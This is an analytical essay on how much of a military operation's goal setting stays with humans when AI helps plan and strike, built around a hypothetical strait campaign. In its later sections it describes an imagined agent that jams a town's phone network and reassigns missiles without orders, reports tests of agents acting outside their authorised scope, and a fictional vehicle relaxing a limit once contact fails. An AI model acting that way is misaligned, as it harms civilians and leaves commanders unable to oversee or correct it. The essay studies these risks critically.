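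Suppose 200 civilian trucks are driving along the coast among the ten launchers. With a strict setting, the software recognises seven launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the trucks, or two, for launchers. With a looser setting, it recognises nine but mistakes 5 percent of the trucks, or ten. The looser setting therefore finds two more launchers but misidentifies eight more trucks. Whoever chooses between the settings is deciding how much risk to civilians is acceptable for finding more launchers, which is part of setting the operation's goals. Under a scheme that reserved only the top-level goals for humans, an engineer might make this choice without any commander noticing.

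Choosing early is a problem because the right setting depends on facts that nobody has yet. If the town starts to evacuate and puts 1,000 trucks on the road, destroying the same two extra launchers means hitting 40 extra trucks. The military advantage of destroying a launcher also shrinks as the 72 hours run out.

Santoro anticipates part of this objection. If a situation is so new that a model trained on extensive data can't handle it, he asks, why would a single exhausted operator do better? This is a good reply when the operator has seconds to decide and has no more information than the machine. It is weaker when the operator has heard about the evacuation on the radio, or can hold fire and look again. A bad setting also repeats its mistake with every similar van, while a soldier who misreads one van has made only one mistake. Santoro's monitors might notice the pattern, but probably only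 after several strikes.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control while the weapon is in use, and that forces may have to design and use such weapons at human speed.

### How far ahead a person can decide

Deciding in advance is normal in war, so the dispute is about how far ahead a person can make a decision and have it still count as their own. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to find that limit in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023). They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as physical safety or privacy. They hold that people should make all moral decisions, but that machines may carry out decisions people have already made.

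Van Diggelen and colleagues find no sharp boundary between carrying out a moral decision and making one. They begin with a guided torpedo. Most people would not say that it makes a moral decision when it hits a ship, because humans made that decision before launching it. A smart naval mine is less clear, because people program it to explode when it detects a certain ship's sound signature, and it then waits. An unmanned vessel instructed to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat is less clear still. Experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders.

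The three weapons differ in two ways that affect this judgement: how long they can take to strike, and how precisely a person has described the target. A torpedo travelling at 50 knots covers ten kilometres in about six and a half minutes, while a mine could wait until after a ceasefire. The torpedo's crew chose a particular ship, but the people who sent out the unmanned vessel left it to apply the word "threat". In the strait, a weapon that searches an empty beach for launchers for ten minutes is fairly close to the torpedo. A system ordered to keep the strait open for 72 hours is closer to the unmanned vessel, and might have to classify a fishing boat with armed men aboard as a threat or not. Goals are usually this broad, so a person who sets only goals has decided rather little in advance.

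Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a trade-off between prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, and real-time control, exercised during it. Prior control gives people more time to think but less information about the situation. They usually favour a combination, with people making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and adjusting the plan at the last minute. Prior control works well for the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Navies use its autonomous mode only in open water and against high-speed missiles, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Those conditions are much easier to predict than a port town on the third night of an operation.

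The Dutch team also had eight soldiers carry out a simulated mission with unarmed robot dogs. Some said that meaningful human control was important, but not if it meant more work, such as approving many of the robots' actions. A simulation with eight people is weak evidence, but their comments help explain why armed forces find making decisions in advance appealing.

### A human decision for each use of force

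Some critics of autonomous weapons think approval in advance is never enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) report in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro insist that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. In the strait, a person would have to review the evidence on each launcher shortly before the strike and decide whether to go ahead. Software could still find the launcher and guide the missile.

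Humanitarian organisations share much of this reasoning. The ICRC (2026) objects that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, ban the use of any autonomous weapon against human beings, and strictly regulate the rest. It does not call for a human decision before every shot. Such rules might allow a weapon that could attack only launchers, on a stretch of coast without civilians, but they would prohibit one that searched for launcher crews.

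For more than a decade, Human Rights Watch has campaigned to keep meaningful human control over decisions to use force. Its *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) extends this concern to other military uses of AI. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) covers policing as well as war, because human rights law applies in both. One of the 2025 report's arguments is that every human being has inherent worth, and that a machine violates a person's dignity by deciding to kill on the basis of data. Software cannot value a life, and it has no compassion that might make it hold back. Human Rights Watch says, in a passage quoted by the American news site Common Dreams, that these concerns would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

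Better technology therefore wouldn't defeat the dignity argument, but the argument has other difficulties. Artillery crews who shell a wood because enemy soldiers may be in it don't consider any individual soldier's worth either. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons can be said to violate dignity in several ways, but so can other technologies and ways of killing. She advised campaigners to use a mixture of objections.

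A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to a stretch of coast faces the fact that people will die, just as the gunners did, so a defender of the argument can't distinguish the two cases on that ground. To rule out the weapon but allow the artillery, the defender has to show that having software select victims is worse than killing people without selecting them. Perhaps it is, because the software treats a person as a match for a profile, but this claim needs more defence than it usually gets.

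A ban on targeting people also fits the dignity argument imperfectly. A weapon that recognises a crewed missile launcher kills the crew, just as one that recognises their faces would. The ban makes more sense as a way to protect civilians, because software could mistake a civilian for a fighter far more easily than it could mistake a car for a missile launcher.

A rule that a person must decide on every use of force could also endanger a ship, because its crew might not have time to approve each shot at an incoming missile. A person's presence doesn't guarantee control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) warns that a human supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. And the rule doesn't cover who chooses the objective, so a person could approve every strike in an operation that a machine had designed.

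### A share that varies by function and risk

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms usually ask how to divide the work so that people and machines perform well together. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

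The degrees come from a ten-step scale. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 4, the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. A human in the loop corresponds roughly to level 5 and a human on the loop to level 6.

Designers choose a level by first considering its effects on the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm an error could do. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An analyst who used to search for launchers now checks a machine's findings, and may gradually forget how to search.

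Under this model, a force in the strait could automate the collection of drone video almost completely but let software only suggest plans. It might require a person's approval for strikes near the port town but allow automatic fire at missiles already approaching a ship. This is more flexible than a single rule for every attack, and it matches what navies already do with their defensive guns.

One objection is that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so predictions can differ frustratingly from real-life observations. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with this in a reply to the engineer David Kaber. For example, a designer might pick level 5 to keep operators alert and find that they approve everything.

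A more basic problem is that the model's four functions do not include setting the goal. The model shows how to divide a task between humans and machines after somebody has chosen it. Its criteria also concern performance, so they give no reason to keep a function human once a machine performs it reliably and safely. They can't account for an elected government's right to be wrong, because that right does not depend on how well the government performs.

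### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what must be true of a system, and of the people around it, for humans to have meaningful control, rather than starting with a list of functions. Their answer adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to go outside and help someone, but can't, doesn't respond to reasons in the required way. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

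Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these ideas into two conditions they consider necessary. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

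Tracking depends on what the system would do if things were different, so a perfect record so far doesn't prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It got the right answers until somebody showed it a husky in the snow. In the same way, software that had learned to recognise launchers from photographs taken on beaches might find all ten launchers in the strait, and then attack a civilian van parked on the sand.

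Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. In one of their cases, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume military commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine because they lack training. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so the system is outside meaningful human control.

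This puts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven between the two camps in the argument about individual attacks. They agree with Roorda, against Asaro, that a person can be in control without being close to the strike in time or space. But they doubt Roorda's suggestion that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough. A procedure can require generals to make the necessary judgments without giving them the ability to do so. These judgments include whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off immediately.

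They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is guilty. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* objects that the system has to track normative reasons (considerations that count for or against an action), and that tracking the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. For deciding who should set goals, it seems more useful to separate the question of whether humans control a system from the question of whether its purpose is good. A massacre that a dictator orders and machines carry out would then count as a case of human control.

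Human reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges them on a scale from values and norms, through plans, to immediate intentions such as braking or steering right. Its main example is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded well to his immediate intentions, and would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it failed to respond to his more distant intention of arriving safely, because it detected neither the lorry nor that he wasn't going to intervene.

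Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple rule that engineers could use, in which the system acts on the most immediate reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. If an operator in the strait ordered a strike beside the crowded ferry terminal, the system would hold fire because the order conflicted with the government's aim of avoiding a wider war. They note that other designs could give more weight to the operator, and that choosing between designs is a moral question. More automation can therefore sometimes increase human control, if it makes a machine respond better to people's plans.

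This supports the case for humans controlling military AI through goals, but only with respect to tracking. Imagine a control system in the strait that responds perfectly to the government's aims. It would switch to escorting ships if the government cared more about the port town, and it would hold fire if the trucks were carrying refugees. This system satisfies tracking but fails tracing, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The minister who set the goal doesn't know how the system weighs a truck against a launcher, the engineer who does know thinks the commander is responsible, and the commander thinks the software is better at recognising refugees than it is.

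If nobody both understands a system and feels responsible for it, nobody is likely to notice when it stops doing what everyone wants. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that people can appear to be in control while holding "very loose reins", because their general plans take effect through processes they don't really understand. A commander who sets only the goals is in this position unless somebody in the chain can follow how the machine gets from the goal to the strike. Human goal setting is therefore not enough for meaningful control.

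The table below compares who would do what in the strait under each proposal. Where a proposal's supporters do not discuss a function, the entry is inferred from their reasoning.

| Function | Human command, machine control | Trade-offs fixed at the design stage | Human decision for each use of force | Share varies by function and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the political aim and end state | Human | Human | Human | Outside the model |
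| Setting the commander's intent and the tasks | Human | Human | Human | Outside the model |
| Deciding the acceptable harm to the port town | Human sets a risk tolerance, which software applies | Human, before deployment | Human, before each strike | Outside the model, but costly errors call for a larger human share |
| Finding and identifying launchers | Mostly machine | Machine, with error rates that people have chosen | Machine may help | Machine, if reliable |
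| Drafting plans | Machine | Human or machine | Human or machine | Machine may suggest |
| Choosing a plan | Human | Human | Human | Human, if errors would be costly |
| Deciding on each strike | Machine, within the chosen plan | Machine, within preset limits | Human | Human near the town, machine against incoming missiles |
| Watching for failures | Units report when preset conditions arise | Human monitors the whole system | Human checks each strike | Human, with a workload that allows attention |

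## Turning a commander's intent into a machine's objective

Whichever functions an armed force keeps for people, someone has to put their goal into software before machines can plan or fight by it. Planning programs often use an objective function, a formula that scores possible outcomes so that the program can rank its options. Commanders state their goals in ordinary language, and several people rewrite a goal before it becomes a formula. Any of them can change what it means.

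### From a sentence to three numbers

In the strait, the joint force commander might first tell the staff to keep the launchers from firing for three days, destroy them only where that helps, spare the port town, and do nothing that looks like a landing. The commander makes the decisions here, and little is lost because the staff can ask questions and infer what is unsaid. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone gives the wish to avoid casualties as an example of an intent that people with common training share without mentioning it.

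A staff officer then drafts a written order, which the commander signs. The order is to suppress ten launchers for 72 hours, minimise harm to the town and avoid appearing to prepare a landing. Armed forces use standard formats and vocabulary for orders because people easily misread ordinary language. But the written order loses the commander's tone, which was a clue to how badly the commander wants to spare the town. "Minimise" doesn't specify how many launchers the force should leave alone to save one life.

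A program can't calculate with "suppress" or "minimise harm", so an analyst or engineer has to choose things it can count. Suppose they choose the number of launchers destroyed, the expected number of civilian deaths, and the estimated risk of a wider war. These are reasonable choices, but they change the goal. The commander wanted to destroy launchers only where that helped, and the formula gives points for every one. A plan that frightens a launcher's crew into keeping its radar off for three days gives the commander what he wanted but scores no points. Escorting the ships at night scores none either. Since escorts carry some risk to civilians, the program would rank them below doing nothing, even though nobody decided to rule them out.

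The numbers also differ in reliability. Analysts can often check from photographs whether a launcher has been destroyed. But they have no long record of similar operations from which to calculate a 10 percent risk of a wider war, so that figure is somebody's judgement. The program's formula treats it the same way as a count of destroyed launchers.

### Who sets the weight

Suppose the program has produced two plans and scores them like this:

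Score = 10 × launchers destroyed − w × expected civilian deaths − 1 × risk of a wider war, in percentage points

The letter w stands for the weight on a civilian death, meaning how many points the plan loses for each one.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed | 9 | 7 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 6 | 1 |
| Risk of a wider war | 10% | 3% |
| Score if w = 1 | 74 | 66 |
| Score if w = 2.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
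| Score if w = 5 | 50 | 62 |

Plan A scores 90 − 6w − 10, or 80 − 6w. Plan B scores 70 − w − 3, or 67 − w. They tie when 13 = 5w, or w = 2.6. Plan A scores higher when w is below 2.6, and plan B scores higher when w is above it. At the tie, one expected death counts as much as about a quarter of a launcher.

A programmer who typed in 2 as a placeholder, meaning to ask someone later, would have ranked plan A first, even though it has five more expected deaths than plan B. Choosing that number is a decision about goals, even if the programmer doesn't realise it.

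The weight of 1 on the risk of a wider war is easier to overlook. With that weight, a plan sure to start a wider war loses 100 points, as many as it would gain by destroying all ten launchers. A plan that did both and killed no civilians would score zero, the same as doing nothing. A government that had ordered its force not to widen the war would hardly accept that. If the weight were 3, plan B would win by 61 points to 60 even if civilian deaths counted for nothing.

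The commander could instead set a hard limit, a condition that every plan must meet whatever its score. A limit of two expected deaths rules out plan A and selects plan B at any weight. Commanders can state such a limit in a sentence, and lawyers can check whether a plan meets it. But somebody still has to choose two rather than six, and a plan can meet the limit while risking many more deaths. A plan with a 1 percent chance of sinking a ferry and killing all 150 people aboard has 1.5 expected deaths, so it passes. If no plan meets every limit, the program must either return nothing or relax a limit, and its designers will have decided in advance which it does.

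When the program ranks the plans, the commander may see only the top few. At w = 2.5, plan A leads by 65 points to 64.5, but a list with A at the top doesn't show that a slightly higher weight would reverse the order. The staff could instead tell the commander that plan A destroys two more launchers but brings five more expected deaths and seven more percentage points of risk. A commander can decide that without knowing about w. The staff can't present two thousand plans this way, so somebody has to use the formula to shorten the list, and the weights then determine which plans the commander never sees.

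Formulas do have an advantage over instinct. An officer who compares the plans by feel is also weighing launchers against deaths, but nobody can check how much weight the officer gives each, or whether it was the same yesterday. When that weight is a number in a formula, a commander, a lawyer or a later inquiry can find it and argue about it.

After the first strikes, analysts enter the damage into the program using the categories the engineer chose, so nobody can tell from the feedback that the categories were wrong. If shipowners are too frightened to sail, the strait is closed in practice, but a program that counts wrecked launchers would record a success.

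### When the measure becomes the target

The body count in the American war in Vietnam is the standard example of a military measure that went wrong. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, had been a manager at Ford and brought its methods of quantitative analysis to the Pentagon. Holding territory or cities showed little about who was winning, so the number of enemy dead became the measure of progress. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) recounts that units exaggerated the enemy's losses and played down their own to please their superiors. Even an honest count would not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure of success.

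A measure can be good evidence as long as nobody has a reason to influence it. Before promotions depended on it, a high body count might have suggested that a unit was winning its battles. Once superiors rewarded high counts, officers could raise them by inventing bodies or by killing people whose deaths did nothing to win the war. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law.

Software can go wrong in a similar way, even though it has no superiors to please, because it searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose the opponent puts five wooden decoys on an empty beach. If the sensors can't tell the decoys from real launchers, a plan that hits the decoys and four real launchers earns 90 points, the same as a plan that hits nine real launchers. It would also kill fewer civilians, so it would rank higher. Even without decoys, if the program compares thousands of plans and each estimate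 contains some error, the plan it ranks first will often be one whose harm was underestimated.

Gallitelli, a major in the Italian army, calls metrics indispensable for working out how large a force a task needs. But he objects to treating them as a forecast of who will win, because they leave out factors such as morale, surprise and the will to fight.

### Giving the order in plain words

A commander who uses a language model can type the intent in ordinary English instead of writing a formula. In an early example, *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to draft courses of action. The commander enters the mission objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of friendly and hostile units with their positions. In one version, the commander can also add a map image. The model's instructions include excerpts from military doctrine.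 Within seconds, the model produces plans, each with a name, a short description and one command for every friendly unit. The commander picks a plan, asks for changes in plain words, and approves the final version.

The model can choose routes and decide which unit attacks which enemy, but it can't change the mission. It can give each unit only two kinds of command: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The doctrine in its instructions mentions defence and withdrawal, but the model has no command for either. A commander could have typed in that the launchers in the strait should be kept from firing rather than destroyed, but the model would still have had to order an attack.

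Goecks and Waytowich tested their system, COA-GPT, in an adapted version of the video game StarCraft II. The mission was to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize a point on the far side. They generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. The best version averaged 3.4 percent below a human expert, who had the advantage of steering the units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT's units followed one command from start to finish. COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did. The enemy kept to fixed positions and a fixed patrol. The human feedback was the same two scripted instructions each time, so the test shows that the model could follow those corrections but provides very little evidence about whether it would understand a different commander.

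The scoring rules also reflect decisions about goals. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. Losing six units to destroy seven scored the same as destroying one without loss. Goecks and Waytowich list no points for seizing the point on the far side, which was the mission's ultimate aim, and none for sparing civilians. Gallitelli warns that counting enemy losses like this could repeat the mistake of the body count. The warning is fair if staff use the scores to choose between plans, but it applies less to the drafting, because the instructions Goecks and Waytowich gave the model didn't include the scoring rules.

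Planning software has since improved a great deal. In DASH 2, a US Air Force experiment, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the AI plans would have worked. In the follow-up, DASH 3, 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans, according to Nellis Air Force Base. These figures measure whether a plan could work, not whether it is what the commander wanted, so Plans A and B might both pass.

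*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer planner, from Zhengzhou University in China, that breaks a commander's intent into actions for each vehicle or aircraft, checks them against hard constraints such as ammunition, and tests the plan against a simulated opponent that reacts. In simulation, it improved mission success by 19.4 percent over a language model that planned in a single step. Huang and colleagues judge plans by mission success, operational cost and deviation from the intended path, but not by civilian harm.

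Stating the goal in plain words does not remove the problem of the programmer's weight. A language model that recommends plan A has acted as if w were below 2.6, assuming it weighs launchers and the risk of war as the formula does. But nobody chose that weight or wrote it down. It came from the model's training, and it might change if the commander typed "protect the town" instead of "spare the town". Staff could look for the hidden weight by asking the model to choose between many pairs of plans, varying the numbers of deaths and launchers. That would be worth doing, although it would miss anything the staff didn't think to vary.

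Freestone argues that this keeps happening because ordinary language leaves gaps that code can't. A programmer has to spell out everything the computer will need, while a speaker relies on the listener to fill in the rest from context. Even people in the same army can fill the gaps wrongly, as when a vague order led to the disastrous charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War. An AI agent that turns an order into code, or into entries on a form for another program, also has to fill the gaps, and can lose the commander's intent in the process. Freestone advises the Australian Army against using such systems for tasks that need a high level of trust or autonomous decisions. His low opinion of what agents can do may soon be out of date, but the argument about gaps doesn't depend on it, since even a brilliant officer new to the staff would have to guess how much the commander cares about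 the town.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twenty current models fill such gaps during mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a plan. The models read packets of documents about ten invented crises and wrote a brief on each. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 expert-written requirements. One requirement, similar to the strait example, was to recognise that an operation to protect civilians must stay separate, in fact and in appearance, from a regime-change plan still awaiting approval.

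The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Across the pooled models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when the model had to infer it. The models did best at listing the limits on the operation (72 percent) and much worse at identifying the information the commander would need before deciding (31 percent). About six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard for a commander to catch when checking the machine's work because there is no wrong sentence to notice. If the brief for the strait never mentions that bombing the coast road might look like preparation for a landing, the commander has to think of it unprompted.

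These results don't show that people would do better, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs from human staffs for comparison. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which makes planning software for the US military, including Defense Llama and Thunderforge, both listed in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). The benchmark's overall score also depends on weights its designers chose, with nine points for meeting a critical requirement and two for meeting a slightly important one.

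### Building the intent into the system

Some researchers want commanders to put more of their intent into the software, and to do so earlier. In May 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University set out one such approach, SYNTHComm, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They argue that a person who approves only the final strike comes in too late, because the software has by then positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Approving every earlier step would take too long, so they would translate the commander's intent into constraints and weighting functions that operate throughout the mission.

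Their model sorts a system's behaviour by how quickly it changes. The slow part includes the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives, and the fast part includes reactions to local events. A weighting function sets how much each part affects the system's actions. In the strait, sparing the town would belong to the slow part and would always keep its full influence. Chasing a launcher that has just moved would belong to the fast part, and the weighting could suppress it near the ferry terminal. The machine couldn't rewrite the intent, but it could adjust the balance between human and machine control as risk, context and its own confidence changed.

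Annett and Giordano are right that late approval can leave a person with little to decide, but their remedy is much less convincing. They don't explain the hard part, which is how to turn "spare the town" into a weighting function. They use the same symbol for the system's final behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in a caption, so it isn't clear how an engineer would calculate either. Speed is also a poor guide to importance, since a column of refugees can reach the coast road in ten minutes and the government can change its mind about the war overnight.

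The 2026 article describes authority as moving from decisions in real time to the design and calibration of the system. Whoever calibrates the system would then set w, and might be an engineer working months before the operation. An earlier version, in Annett and Giordano's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), left more authority with people in the field. System architects would write the basic logic, commanders would set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors would override the system where necessary. It also required immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets, on the ground that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately. The 2026 article doesn't report that they now can. Neither publication includes a test, so SYNTHComm remains a proposal.

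### Commanding a machine like a subordinate

When a subordinate chooses how to achieve a commander's goal, as the squadron leader with the jammed radio did, armies call it mission command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) proposes extending this to machines. It argues that meaningful human control requires people to supervise the machine too closely, which is hard when an enemy is jamming the link. Instead, the commander would state the purpose and end state, set limits on risk, and specify when the machine must report back. The machine would choose how to carry out the mission within those limits.

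In one illustrative story, a driverless vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one with some cover and tells it to put concealment before speed. If a change of route adds more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to contact the commander, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour while it is under way.

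Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as what a good human subordinate would be expected to do. It is probably the right choice for an ambulance, since waiting by a fallen tree could kill the patient. But the system relaxed the 5 percent limit as soon as the link failed, which is when a commander most needs to know what the machine will do. Under the same arrangement in the strait, the commander might set a limit of two expected deaths. The opponent could then jam the link, and the system could find that switching to plan A would destroy two more launchers. If it may relax a limit to serve the wider intent, it could accept six expected deaths, and the commander's approval afterwards would do nothing to protect the people in the town.

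Hepworth and colleagues make clear that the story is fiction, and they report no trial with a real vehicle. Yet an earlier assessment of whether machines can work from a commander's intent was "yes and no", and they use the story to revise it to "yes". An invented vehicle that understands its orders can't support that revision. They acknowledge that a real one would need the intent in a form a machine can act on, and suggest building on Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for teams of people and machines. They also point out that studies of shared understanding have measured only the humans' understanding, and that nobody has defined what it would mean for the machine to understand.

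Their approach could still improve an order if the commander goes through the limits one by one and states which the machine may cross when it is out of contact. The vehicle's commander never did that. If an order doesn't specify whether two expected deaths is a limit or a preference, the designers' default determines which it is.

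## How machines come to shape or choose objectives

A commander who signs every order can still end up pursuing aims that a machine has chosen. Planning software may omit plans that would serve the government's wishes, an AI agent may take steps that nobody ordered, and repeated AI advice may gradually change what the commander wants. All of this can happen without anyone breaking the force's rules that reserve goal setting for humans.

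### Filtering the plans

Suppose the government in the strait example has secretly promised to keep aircraft out of a neighbouring state's airspace, and the neighbour has agreed to stay neutral in return. The joint force commander knows about the promise, but it is too secret to enter in the planning program. The program drafts 200 plans, 20 of which happen to avoid the neighbour's airspace, and shows the commander the three with the highest scores.

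The scores take no account of the promise. If they are also unrelated to it, then as far as the neighbour is concerned the program might as well have drawn the three plans at random. The chance that all three break the promise is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the time, none of the plans on the screen lets the commander keep the promise. The program would have to show seven plans for a better than even chance that at least one does. Even with ten, there is a 34 percent chance that none does.

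A real ranking could easily do worse. If the shortest flights to the launchers cross the neighbour's territory, plans that avoid it will tend to destroy fewer launchers and score lower. If only 2 of the 50 highest-scoring plans kept the promise, three plans drawn at random from those 50 would all break it 88 percent of the time.

The commander can reject all three options and ask for more. This works well when the problem is visible on a map, as a flight path is, but less well when the missing aim doesn't appear there, such as letting the opponent's president back down without humiliation. A commander with an hour left may also settle for the least bad option.

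Human staffs also cut long lists down to a few plans, but armies have routines for checking that everyone understands the goal the same way. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two. In a confirmation briefing, subordinate commanders restate the mission and the intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. Madison and colleagues blame the lack of face-to-face briefings for confusion at the battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, where an American aircraft mistakenly attacked a US Marine unit.

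A planning program could similarly list the operation's aims before it displays any plans. The commander might then notice that the neighbour isn't on the list. Without such a check, people may end up merely supervising the output of a system they don't adequately understand, which is what Madison and colleagues fear.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, treats the ability to structure choices as a source of military power. A force can use AI to filter information, order options and speed up commitment, which leaves an opponent with fewer responses and politicians with less opportunity to intervene. Annett is mainly concerned with opponents, but the planning program in the strait also limits the choices of the commander who uses it, and it may leave the commander's own politicians less opportunity to intervene. Annett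 and Giordano propose human influence throughout the process, but this would save the neighbour's neutrality only if one of the people involved knew about the promise.

### Steps that nobody ordered

An AI agent can change the goals of an operation while following its orders exactly, because it chooses the intermediate steps itself. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025), an essay from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, warns that such a system might need people only for final approval.

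An agent with the task of suppressing ten launchers for 72 hours moves two drones away from the shipping lane to get better pictures of the coast road. It jams the local phone network, which the port's ambulance service also uses, to cut the launcher crews off from their headquarters. It saves missiles the commander had meant for protecting ships so that it can use them on the third night. Each step serves the task, but the commander never decided how much harm the operation may cause, including whether the town can do without ambulances for a night.

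Commanders have this problem with people as well. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, ask what happens when a tactical initiative in effect replaces the operation's original goals. A squadron leader who jammed the phones would probably mention it at the next briefing, and would know without a written order that ambulances matter. An agent could take hundreds of such steps in an hour, far too many for anyone to discuss. In 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests in which frontier AI agents acted outside their authorised scope.

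How much of the goal setting passes to a machine depends partly on how much discretion it has. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) illustrates this with an alarm clock. A clock that wakes its owner interferes with the owner's wish to sleep, but it is still only a tool. If it recommended finding a job with a later start, it would be more like a coach, because it would be weighing one of its owner's aims against another.

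Probasco and Jang apply this distinction to drones. A drone that only relays radio messages is a tool. Their imaginary Thompson drone, which may choose between local and global goals, is a coach. It would weigh two global goals, protecting civilians and destroying the enemy, and might recommend a local one, such as holding fire while someone reassesses the situation. If it threatened to shoot soldiers who disobeyed, it would be an enforcer. A coach differs from an enforcer in that people are free to ignore it, though Probasco and Jang stress that this freedom comes in degrees. Soldiers can still ignore a drone that reports them to headquarters, for example, but doing so has consequences.

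The agent that jams the phones doesn't fit this scheme very well. It can't force the commander to do anything, and the commander could easily cancel the jamming. But the commander doesn't know about the jamming, so the agent has chosen a goal for the operation. The freedom to overrule a machine protects human goal setting only if someone learns what the machine has chosen in time to overrule it.

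Commanders could let an agent choose its own steps within the area and resources its order assigns, but require it to request approval before doing anything that affects people outside the task. The agent would then have to request approval for the jamming and the missiles. But someone would need to specify which effects require approval, and an agent that didn't recognize that ambulances depend on phones wouldn't request approval for the jamming.

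### Advice that changes what people want

Even when a person makes the final decision, an AI that only gives advice could end up effectively in charge. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that using AI only for advice seems safer. But they warn that decisions about war involve so much information that people may come to rely on the AI's advice and carry out its proposals with minimal deliberation.

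Advice could also change the goals of people who do deliberate, even if they never accept it. Suppose a commander begins by accepting at most two expected civilian deaths in a plan. Every night the program recommends a plan with six, and the commander rejects it but compromises by moving the limit a quarter of the way towards six. The limit rises from 2 to 3, then to 3.75, then to about 4.3, more than doubling in three nights. The quarter is made up, and a stubborn commander might not move at all.

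Anchoring is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too heavily on a first suggestion. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an apparent case at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, in a wargame about the Pacific for officers on a staff course. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution and got a plan that looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. About thirty minutes into play, the players realised the plan was flawed. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

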